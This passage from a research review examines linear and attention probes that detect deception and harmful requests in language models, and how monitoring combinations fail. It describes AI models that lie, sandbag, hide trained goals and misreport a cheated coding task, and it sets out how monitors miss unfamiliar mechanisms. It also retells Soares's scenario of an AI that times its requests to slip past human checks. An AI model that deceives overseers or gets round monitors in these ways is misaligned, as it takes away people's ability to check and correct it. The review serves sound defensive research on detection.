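Ying and colleagues also found directions that are shared by some groups of datasets but not all. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this to get several general directions. They then removed these, along with the directions shared by smaller groups, and trained new probes on one dataset at a time. Each new probe still worked on its own dataset but did little better than chance on the others. This shows that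 activations contain information about truth that is specific to one kind of statement, though some of this information may reflect incidental differences in how another language model, which wrote most of the statements, worded true and false ones.

### Is sycophancy a different kind of lie?

The failure on sycophantic lies is harder to dismiss than the one on the inverted dataset. Companies first train a language model to predict text, then train it to be a helpful chat assistant, a step called post-training. Probes trained on factual, definitional, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the version of Llama-3.3-70B without post-training, but 0.62 in the chat version. The smaller Llama and Qwen models showed a similar drop. Post-training seems to make the models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, which is better evidence of a real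 difference inside the model than one failed transfer would be.

The sycophantic answers may not have been lies. A model told that a mathematician disagrees may revise its belief and answer sincerely, in which case a probe for statements the model believes are false should not respond. Chat models might defer sincerely more often, which could produce the same drop after post-training. A probe trained on the sycophancy dataset could also learn to detect conflict between the user's answer and the model's own instead of detecting lies, because the lies and their controls use the same question and biography but differ in which answer the user prefers.

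To see which directions matter to the model, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B while it chose between a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,024 factual questions. They measured

Δ = change in [log *P*(right answer) − log *P*(wrong answer)]

Directions specific to one dataset raised the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small: they change the odds by about 5 and 7 percent. When the model already strongly favored the right answer, the effects were +0.10 and −0.11.

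Narrow directions don't always do better, though, since the one for sycophancy did more harm than the general direction. The results seem to depend on whether the direction suits the test. Directions from factual datasets help with factual questions, and the general direction also contains variation related to sycophancy. The results might have been different on questions where a user pushes for a wrong answer.

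### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception is inherently heterogeneous and that no single probe will detect all of it. They trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the facts in the reply, the tokens and the layer. The pair of prompts accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in AUROC, and the other three factors accounted for at most 3 percent each. In Llama-3.3-70B, the pair of prompts accounted for 71.0 percent.

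This shows that the choice of prompts matters, but not that different lies need different probes. The analysis would give the same result if some prompts produced better probes for every kind of deception. The four factors varied in the analysis did not include the kind of deception.

Their main evidence comes from ten datasets, which include lies told under pressure, disinformation and deliberate underperformance. They wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffs, white lies, concealment and forgery, and trained a probe on each pair.

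| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The gap between the last two figures probably overstates how much one gains by matching the probe to the type of deception. The researchers picked the best probe for each dataset by its score on that same dataset, and the highest of 16 scores is likely to be partly luck. For example, if 16 equally good probes differed only through independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, the top scorer would look about 0.07 better than it is. Noise of this size is plausible for the smallest dataset, which has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers.

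Natarajan and colleagues checked whether the best probe on each dataset came first by luck. They split each dataset in half, found the best probe on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other. The same probe came first 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. Luck therefore doesn't fully explain the result, but they report only rankings, not how much the winning probe's AUROC fell on the second half.

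They also generated a new dataset for each type of deception, so they could choose the matching probe in advance. The matching probe ranked in the top three for its own type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected if the rankings were random. It beat the original probe in 12 cases, but on several types, many of the mismatched probes did well too. Each type seems to have some signal of its own, but the types also seem to share a good deal. The probes' scores also suggest this. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were highly correlated, with an average of 0.85, while those for counterfeit evidence were less correlated with the rest.

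The most informative comparison may be with probes trained directly on part of each dataset. These reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the activations nearly always contained information that separated honest from deceptive answers, and even the best-matched instruction pairs missed much of it. On questions about known facts where the model was under pressure to lie, the original pair scored 0.374 and the best-matched pair 0.697. Both figures are low enough that the better one may come from a less flawed probe, not from a match with a distinct mechanism. (The probes trained on each dataset could have used incidental features as well, so 0.993 isn't proof that they detected deception.)

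The benefit of more varied prompts has also proved hard to reproduce. Cooney and colleagues trained instruction-pair probes on 31 models with Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data. On a new set of prompted lies, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.84 with the original data to 0.81 with the varied data. The varied data raised accuracy in some models, such as Qwen 3.6 27B (from 0.84 to 0.92), and lowered it in others, such as the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B (from 0.95 to 0.82). If the prompts had isolated distinct mechanisms for lying, one would expect more consistent results, at least in such similar models.

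### A good signal under bad weights

A probe can fail to transfer even when its training data contain a signal that would transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026) show this for Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with honest and deceptive answers, then tested it on reports about insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Its AUROC was 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

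They then restricted the probe to a subset of the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the probe's results on the new dataset, and stopped when no addition helped. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, not far below probes trained on those datasets (0.936 and 0.869).

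The role-play data therefore contained directions that worked on the new datasets, but the ordinary probe gave too much weight to features peculiar to role-play. On this explanation, deception is confounded with something else in the training data, such as a theatrical tone, and the probe learns that instead.

Yoo and Skapars used labels from the new dataset to choose among 100 components, so they could have found some that separate the new answers for reasons unrelated to deception. They tested the probes on answers they had not used for the selection, but those answers came from the same dataset and would share its quirks. They also tried a selection that used no labels from the new datasets, in which a language model read the role-play examples at both ends of each component and rated how likely the contrast was to apply elsewhere. The 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading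 but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The original failure on insider trading was therefore probably due to the training data, but it remains possible that in sandbagging the model relies on something that role-play lies mostly lack.

### When two signals always agree

With some training sets, no choice of components determines which of two signals the probe learns. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report that value if the user is an ally and the opposite value if the user is a rival.

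Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In all of them, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same. The labels would be identical if the researcher had set out to detect the prescribed answer, so the data can't determine which of the two the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two are always opposites, so for any given probe

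AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

and a probe that follows the prescribed answer will look like a truth detector that has gone badly wrong.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. In the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on conversations with both scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them, and the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Because the prompt states the secret value, the second probe may have been detecting a retained copy of it rather than anything the model uses to lie.

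Perfect aliasing doesn't always reverse the probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, and their probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 with rivals.

Retraining a probe for every condition can also exaggerate the differences between conditions. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions to deceive rivals. When each instruction got its own probe, trained on conversations with allies, AUROCs with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if the wording of the instruction changed how the model represented the truth. A single probe, trained once and applied to all 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, its own probe and the single probe were both perfect on allies, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively on the same conversations with rivals. The model's weights were the same throughout, so most of the apparent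 difference between instructions came from the probes.

Aliasing could explain some failures in other studies, such as Natarajan and colleagues' AUROC of 0.374, though Jayabahu did not reproduce them. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company, and an airline executive asks about known software problems. The model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may respond when the model departs from what its role requires. An honest answer is also the expected one in ordinary conversation, so a probe trained there could detect either dishonesty or a departure from what is expected.

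### Lies in the same words as the truth

On one widely used dataset, linear probes trained on other lies usually score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The lies in this dataset are models' denials that they know the answers to hazardous questions they can answer. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested such probes in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and found an AUROC of 0.14 in an early layer and 0.13 in a later one. A probe trained on half of the dataset itself, using activations from the model's answer to a follow-up question, reached about 0.95.

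*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly simple reason for results like this. In Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies in the dataset are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking only whether a reply denies knowing the answer gives an AUROC of 0.916, without using the activations. A probe will therefore score very high if it associates denials with lying and very low if it associates them with honesty. An instruction-pair probe scored 0.109 in layer 20 and 0.936 in layer 40, where even some random directions scored above 0.92. A score on the full dataset, whether high or low, isn't much evidence about how a model lies.

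To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of Llama's replies, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The researchers compared two ways of telling the lies from the honest replies.

For the first, they had the model play honest and deceptive characters, including some who know something and deny it, and subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other. One of the persona directions transferred well between sets of lies, with an average AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. But on the identical replies, the main persona directions scored 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random directions, which reached 0.733. The persona directions seem to track a reply's wording more than whether the model knows the answer.

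For the second, the researchers wrote 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question and subtracted one set's average from the other's. The resulting knowledge direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|
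| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The result is clear in two models, narrow in Qwen and absent in Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. In Mistral, one of the persona directions also beat the random directions. The lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions, so a difference in topic could have contributed to the result.

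These results suggest that models carry at least two signals relevant to lying, one for the information they hold and another for the manner of a deceptive character. A single lie could involve both signals, so this isn't yet evidence of two mechanisms for lying. But a probe trained on one dataset can rely on the first signal while a probe trained on another relies on the second. Each probe can then fail on the other's dataset, even if the model lies in the same way in both.

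### Lies on instruction and lies without it

Most training data for deception probes come from models that researchers told to lie, whereas a model that lies in ordinary use does so without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt contained a scenario, a fact and a question about that fact. Some prompts told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate something or to omit the fact, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. Another language model judged whether the answers to the incentive-only prompts were honest.

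The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the 0.01 expected by chance. Probes trained on one kind of deception also worked well on the other, though not equally well both ways. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception, compared with 1.00 for the probe trained on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.89 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.93 for the probe trained on spontaneous deception.

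Probes transferred much worse when they had to identify the type of deception. One trained on instructed examples correctly identified 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5 percent of honest answers, so it must have classified many of the lies as honest. This looks more like a problem with the training data than a sign of separate mechanisms. In the instructed examples, the prompt specifies the type of deception, so a probe can succeed by detecting traces of the instruction. Spontaneous examples contain no such instruction, so a probe trained on them had to use something else. It correctly identified 100 percent of instructed fabrications and 92 percent of instructed omissions.

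Luikham also steered the model by adding each direction while it answered prompts of both kinds. The judge rated deception from 0 to 100:

| Prompts and type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive only, fabrication | 6 | 85 | 46 |
| Incentive only, omission | 50 | 76 | 88 |
| Told to be honest, fabrication | 0 | 78 | 22 |
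| Told to be honest, omission | 1 | 82 | 81 |

The two directions are nearly interchangeable for omission, but the instructed direction is much stronger for fabrication. Subtracting either direction also reduced deception in both settings.

These directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. In a layer just after the ones Luikham steered, the instructed and spontaneous directions at that token were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Studies of refusal also found nearly perpendicular directions with similar effects, and the explanation may be the same. An instruction and an incentive could start separate computations that lead into a shared later stage. This is some of the better evidence for heterogeneity in deception, because it comes from interventions and not just probes. But the usual caution about strong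 steering applies, since in one check subtracting random directions turned 35 percent of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 97 percent for the instructed direction and 86 percent for the spontaneous one. Luikham studied only one model and didn't ablate the components that produce one kind of deception to see whether the other remained.

### How far does one broad probe get?

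If narrow training data cause many of the failures, probes trained on a wide range of lies should transfer better. *Rift (2026)* reports a limited success even with narrow data. In models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, probes trained on English lies perfectly detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, though in every case the researchers had told the models to lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. In nearly all of these, the contradicting fact was in the transcript or was common knowledge. They trained four kinds of probe, ranging from averages of linear probes to a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens at once.

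They then tested the probes on deception missing from the training data. Some models had secretly pursued a second task while using software tools. The best probes distinguished the steps that served the secret task from innocent ones with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks. The researchers also tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. Chinese models often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and all four kinds of probe detected these answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except in the smallest model.

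Performance on the secret tasks kept improving as the training set grew to its full size. This is hard to reconcile with the view that each kind of deception needs its own probe, and it supports the idea that earlier probes failed largely because they were trained on too few kinds of lie. Successful transfer to new kinds is also stronger evidence of a common signal than the results of Ying and colleagues' joint probe, which was tested only on kinds it had been trained on.

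The common signal may partly be a product of the method. In most tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after the model's answer and compared the probe's scores with "Yes" and "No" inserted as the reply. To process the question, the model may have to compare its earlier answer with the information it has stored, and this could produce the same signal for lies that arose in different ways. In models trained to deny a hidden goal, the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" was about as informative as the transformer probe, with median AUROCs of 0.913 and 0.908. The results show that a wide range of lies have something detectable in common once someone asks about them, but different mechanisms could still produce those lies.

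Models with hidden goals are also the hardest test for older probes. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models and kept only the lies that contradicted a belief shown in the model's written reasoning. The instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these lies, close to guessing. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the threshold. One group of these models denied knowing the user's gender. The probe still did poorly when a prompt produced the same behavior without training, so training the lie into the model wasn't the main cause of the probe's failure there.

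A probe trained on the model's answers to "did you lie?" gave a different result. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 on the prompted version of the gender lie, but its median on the trained models was only 0.65. Training may have changed how those models produce the lie, or how they answer questions about it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did considerably better on seven models of this type and one of their own, with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight. Two models that concealed the user's gender had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.83. The worst result, 0.63, was for a model trained to do badly on mathematics questions in English and to deny it. When the researchers put an example of its poor performance in the conversation before asking, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They suspect that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal.

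In the researchers' own model, the belief seemed to depend on who was asking. They trained it to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on the free plan. The probe caught 94 percent of the denials to business customers and 2 percent of those to free users. The model may therefore have been lying to business customers but answering free users sincerely, even when it gave both the same denial. If so, the low rate for free users was not a failure of the probe.

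## What does a monitor miss if it knows only one of the mechanisms?

A probe can miss a lie because the model produced it through a mechanism the probe wasn't trained on, or because the probe learned the wrong cue from its training data. Researchers often can't tell which happened. For someone using the probe as a monitor, the harm is the same either way and depends on how common the missed lies are.

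### The same probe on two mixtures

Suppose a model produces some unwanted behavior through two mechanisms, A and B. A probe catches 95 percent of the cases that come through A and 10 percent of those that come through B. If a share *p* of all cases come through A, the probe catches

0.95*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)

of the total. When A accounts for 90 percent of cases, this is 0.855 + 0.010, or 86.5 percent. When the two are equally common, it is 0.475 + 0.050, or 52.5 percent. The probe and its threshold are the same in both calculations. The mixture could change because users start asking for different things, because the developer retrains the model, or because people who want to avoid the monitor discover which requests get past it. If every case came through B, the probe would catch 10 percent.

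Testing on the 90/10 mixture would not reveal this. A probe that catches 86.5 percent of each kind would get the same overall score of 86.5 percent, but a change in the mixture would not affect it. The AUROC has the same weakness. If the negatives stay the same, the AUROC on a mixture is the average of the AUROCs on each kind, weighted by how common the kinds are. A probe that scores 0.99 on A and 0.60 on B therefore scores 0.951 on the 90/10 mixture, which looks excellent.

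Studying the conversations the probe flags doesn't reveal the problem either. Out of 1,000 cases split evenly between A and B, the probe catches 475 produced by A and 50 produced by B. Someone who looked only at these would conclude that A accounts for about 90 percent of the behavior. If they retrained the probe on these cases, most of the new training data would come from A too. To find the missing cases, they would have to search the conversations the probe did not flag, which takes a lot of reading when the behavior is rare.

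### What the Gemini probes missed

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google, 2026) shows how large these gaps can be in practice. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt. The researchers tested them on short requests, similar requests placed among very large amounts of code, conversations that become malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks, and requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

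The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector missed. The last column shows the percentage of ordinary long prompts each detector wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Short | Long | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
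| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. The one in the second row had an overall error of 3.53 percent, slightly lower than the 3.71 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model that reads the prompt as text. But the probe missed 88 percent of the long attacks. Its overall error was still low because it raised hardly any false alarms on ordinary traffic, which count ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting is reasonable for a service where nearly all requests are harmless, but it allows a probe to score well overall while missing almost every attack of one kind.

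These failures on long prompts probably don't involve a second mechanism. Suppose the tokens of a harmful request each get a score of 5 from a linear probe and the tokens of ordinary code each get −1. A 1,000-token request has an average score of 5 on its own. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is

(1,000 × 5 − 899,000 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.99

and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. The tokens of the request could have exactly the same activations in both prompts.

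The rolling-window probe supports this explanation. It calculates a weighted average over every run of ten neighboring tokens and uses the highest one. Although it was trained only on short prompts, it missed 3 percent of the long attacks, so the signal must have been available to the other probes. Taking the highest score also makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because a long harmless prompt gives the probe many chances to be wrong. A related design that used the highest-scoring single tokens missed 0.4 percent of the long attacks but flagged 7.8 percent of ordinary long prompts, and a larger version flagged 82 percent.

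The rewritten attacks are harder to explain. Gemini might recognize a request differently when it is part of a story. But even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of these attacks when it read the text, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of the attacks are mislabeled. All the probes were trained on synthetic examples of attacks over several turns, so the results for those attacks show that including a kind of case in the training data doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect it.

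### Holding out whole kinds of cases

If researchers split their examples into training and test sets at random, both sets contain the same kinds of cases in about the same proportions, so the test measures how well a probe does on kinds it has already seen. To estimate how it will do on a new kind, they have to train the probe without any examples of one kind, test it on that kind, and repeat this for each of the others. The lowest score matters as much as the average, because it shows how well the probe would do if the hardest kind became common.

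A probe's results on one held-out kind of attack may not predict its results on another. The attention probe missed 2 percent of known jailbreaks, 43 percent of rewritten attacks and 88 percent of long attacks, having had no training examples of any of the three. The examples used to choose between probes also matter. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. Often another version would have done much better on the test set, so validation results did not reliably predict results on the kinds of prompt in the test.

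Ideally, researchers would test a probe on mechanisms held out of its training, but they usually only have labels for topics or types of request. If ten topics all involve one mechanism, testing across them would make a probe look more general than it is. Circuit transfer and cross-ablation could help by showing which types of request to group together.

Researchers also have to decide which cases a monitor should catch. Goldowsky-Dill, who helped develop the instruction-pair probe for deception, recommends in online comments testing monitors on a broad category of cases, but only if the monitor is meant to cover the whole category and every test case clearly belongs to it. He was responding to a study in which a language model had to look for suspicious code. Some of the hidden tasks it was supposed to notice only made the code longer or renamed variables, so a monitor that ignores them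 may be following its instructions correctly.

For deception, there may not be enough clear cases to hold any out for testing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that several obstacles make such examples hard to collect. This weakens a main attraction of probes, that people can use them without understanding the mechanism they detect. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that this only postpones the work of understanding the mechanism until someone has to validate the probe. Someone who knew how a model produced its lies could predict where a probe would fail. Without that knowledge, they have to find the failures by testing, and they can only test the kinds of lies they have thought of.

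### Training on more kinds, or using more probes

The most obvious remedy is to add examples of B to the training data. This worked for the long attacks, but handling such long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. The remedy also works only if someone has already found B, and covering B may make a single linear probe less accurate on A.

A simple model shows why. Suppose A and B show up in separate features, each with the same amount of independent random noise, and the scores follow bell curves. Suppose also that a probe that reads only A's feature catches 95 percent of A cases with false alarms on 1 percent of harmless ones. A probe that adds the two features together also adds their noise. Its scores vary √2 times as much, so at the same false-alarm rate it catches only about 69 percent of A cases, and 69 percent of B cases. On a test set with 90 percent A cases, the broader probe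 would look worse than the narrow one. (Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and a probe may be able to cancel out much of the noise.)

Two separate probes do better in this model. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, which keeps the total at about 1 percent, each catches about 92 percent of its own kind. For deception, Natarajan and colleagues similarly advise organizations to identify the threats that concern them most and use probes that match them. They suggest that a combination of specialized probes may work better than a universal one.

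The difficulty is that false alarms accumulate. If ten probes each flag 1 percent of harmless conversations, and any one of them can raise an alarm, the total can be as high as 10 percent. If their errors are independent, it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains the behavior, and each probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. A million conversations would then include 100 real cases. One probe would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, and ten independent probes would together flag about 96,000.

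To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1 percent, each of the ten probes would need a rate of about 0.1 percent. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a probe that catches 95 percent of its cases at a 1 percent false-alarm rate would catch only 81 percent at 0.1 percent. The total rises less if the probes tend to flag the same harmless conversations, but probes with similar scores may also miss the same cases. Several of Natarajan and colleagues' probes for different types of deception gave highly correlated scores, so using all of them would probably help less than their number suggests.

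### Reading a stage that the mechanisms share

If A and B lead into the same later stage, a probe could read that stage instead. In the small "or" network described earlier, a probe on *r* trained on examples of only one kind detects both. Refusals on different grounds partly share a stage, which suggests that some real behaviors might be detectable this way too.

The shared stage may come too late to be useful. The broadest lie detectors described earlier read the model's activations after someone asks it whether it told the truth. That is early enough to check an answer before a user sees it, but an agent might already have sent an email or deleted a file by then. Even when the shared stage comes before the first word of the reply, a monitor there leaves less time to respond than one that detects the problem while the model reads the request.

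Harmless cases may also pass through the same stage. If a stage represents saying something untrue, it will probably be active when the model writes fiction. A probe at an earlier stage might distinguish a novelist's request from a fraudster's, but it could miss other routes to the same lie. A monitor can read both stages, but it then needs a rule for when the two readings conflict.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a probe gains by reading several layers, using a probe that detected harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. When the probe read activations from every layer, about 1.4 percent of recorded attacks got past it, and versions that read fewer layers did consistently worse. This may be because different layers contain evidence of different kinds of attack. Or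 the layers may all contain the same evidence with different noise, in which case reading more of them gives a cleaner signal but doesn't cover any new mechanism.

### Adding a monitor of the text

A separate language model that reads the conversation doesn't depend on how the monitored model computed its reply. This matters because researchers have found that optimized inputs can preserve a behavior while making the activations look harmless. Text monitors have blind spots too. Goldowsky-Dill points out that every type of monitoring is much harder when one doesn't know what to look for, and that language models also monitor better when they have examples of the behavior.

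Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's errors differed usefully from those of two language models trained to detect the same material. In ranking about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get around the safeguards, the probe agreed less with the larger language model than the two language models agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the larger language model stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the two language models. They chose each combination's weights on the test data, which somewhat inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

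How one combines the monitors matters a great deal for mechanism B. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 percent of cases of either kind, and its errors are independent of the probe's within each kind. The table shows the percentage of cases caught:

| Arrangement | A | B | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 10 | 52.5 |
| Either monitor can raise an alarm | 99 | 82 | 90.5 |
| Text monitor checks only what the probe flags | 76 | 8 | 42 |
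| The same, with a more sensitive probe | 79 | 23 | 51 |

In the last row, the probe flags 5.5 percent of harmless conversations instead of 1 percent. If its scores follow a bell curve, it then sends the text monitor 99 percent of A cases but only 29 percent of B cases. The text monitor can't catch the rest, however good it is, because it never receives them. Running the text monitor on every conversation solves this, but it takes much more compute, and false alarms from both monitors then count.

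Developers often use the arrangement that takes less compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe screens everything Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes and passes suspicious exchanges to a language model. The system decides whether to block an exchange using a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. When the researchers tried it on real traffic in December 2025 without acting on the results, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the language model, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. The second stage matters for harmless users because the probe alone flagged more legitimate scientific requests than the language models did.

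People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is better evidence than a score on a fixed test set, because the testers could look for kinds of attack that the probe was not trained on. But the result applies to people seeking dangerous information, not to a model that deceives its users unprompted.

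Kramár and colleagues tested a system that uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and otherwise sends the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. A B case with a very low probe score would still go through without a second check. The researchers' findings informed the probes that Google has since put into public versions of Gemini.

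### Late alarms and accidental ones

Anthropic used a similar two-stage system against cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a test in which the model had to exploit weaknesses in a web browser, but the first alarm came after 27 turns on average. An agent can do a lot in 27 turns, so the share of attempts flagged doesn't show how much harm a monitor prevents. The tasks were also openly about attacking software, a kind of case the developers had trained the system to recognize.

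Anthropic also ran probes for dishonesty, emotions, awareness of being tested and other properties on every transcript for most of the model's post-training. Another model grouped and filtered the transcripts with the highest scores, and people read the most worrying ones. A probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model cheated on a programming task. The model had found a finished solution in the project's history and used it without mentioning this in its final report.

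A varied set of probes can evidently catch things that nobody designed it to catch. But this means that a probe's name is an unreliable description of what it detects. One lucky alarm also doesn't show how many similar cases scored low on every probe. Since people read only the highest-scoring transcripts, they would probably miss those cases.

### Deception from harmless steps

Each of these remedies depends on the mechanism, or a similar one, already existing when someone builds the monitor. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares argues that a capable AI could arrive at deception through a new combination of steps, none of which is deceptive by itself.

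He illustrates this with a story about an AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory's human operators. It has been trained to suppress any thought that might lead to deceiving them. When it sends unusually long instructions, the operators stop to check them, so the laboratory takes much longer to start work. The AI's training keeps it from thinking about these checks, so it treats the delay as an unexplained technical problem that might block the laboratory for years.

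The AI tries to find out which instructions cause delays, but the suppression stops its reasoning whenever it gets close to the operators' checks. A part of the AI that detects stalled reasoning then applies a technique that has worked on many other problems. It translates the problem into an abstract network of points and connections and searches the network for a solution. The points include the operators, and the connections include how carefully each of them checks instructions. The search finds that the AI should wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first, which is in effect a way around human review.

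The translated problem doesn't trigger the suppression, which has only ever operated on thoughts about people. Extending the suppression to abstract networks might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or plan routes, which involve the same kind of search. Soares concludes that one can train an AI to avoid particular thoughts with little harm to its abilities, but that training it not to combine useful techniques in new ways would make it much less capable. In his view, it is a fact about the world that deception would help the AI reach its goals, and a good general problem-solver will tend to find and use such facts.

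If he is right, tests that hold out known kinds of deception would underestimate the problem, and good results on today's models would be weak evidence about more capable ones. He sees two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception really wouldn't serve. Or they could ensure that an AI never combines its techniques in this way, which he thinks would require a much deeper understanding of its reasoning than penalizing deception in training does.

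Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, raised several objections to a draft. He thought most people working on honest AI want to train it to report its internal reasoning faithfully, not just penalize it for deception. Soares answered that he had met researchers at major laboratories who thought penalties might be enough, and that training an AI to report honestly could fail in a similar way. Xu also asked why an AI would use something as elaborate as an abstract network to get around its restrictions when simpler ways might be available. Soares considered this a fair question and didn't settle it. A simpler way might be easier for a monitor to detect.

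The story is a thought experiment, and Soares calls its details unlikely. The general argument is more plausible, since capable systems do solve new problems by combining familiar techniques. But a monitor wouldn't necessarily miss every such combination. Even in the story, the AI represents the operators and how carefully they check its work, and a probe might detect that information in a form that the suppression missed. Broad lie detectors have worked on new kinds of lies, but this is only mildly reassuring here, because the AI in the story only has to choose when to send its instructions and never has to make a false statement.

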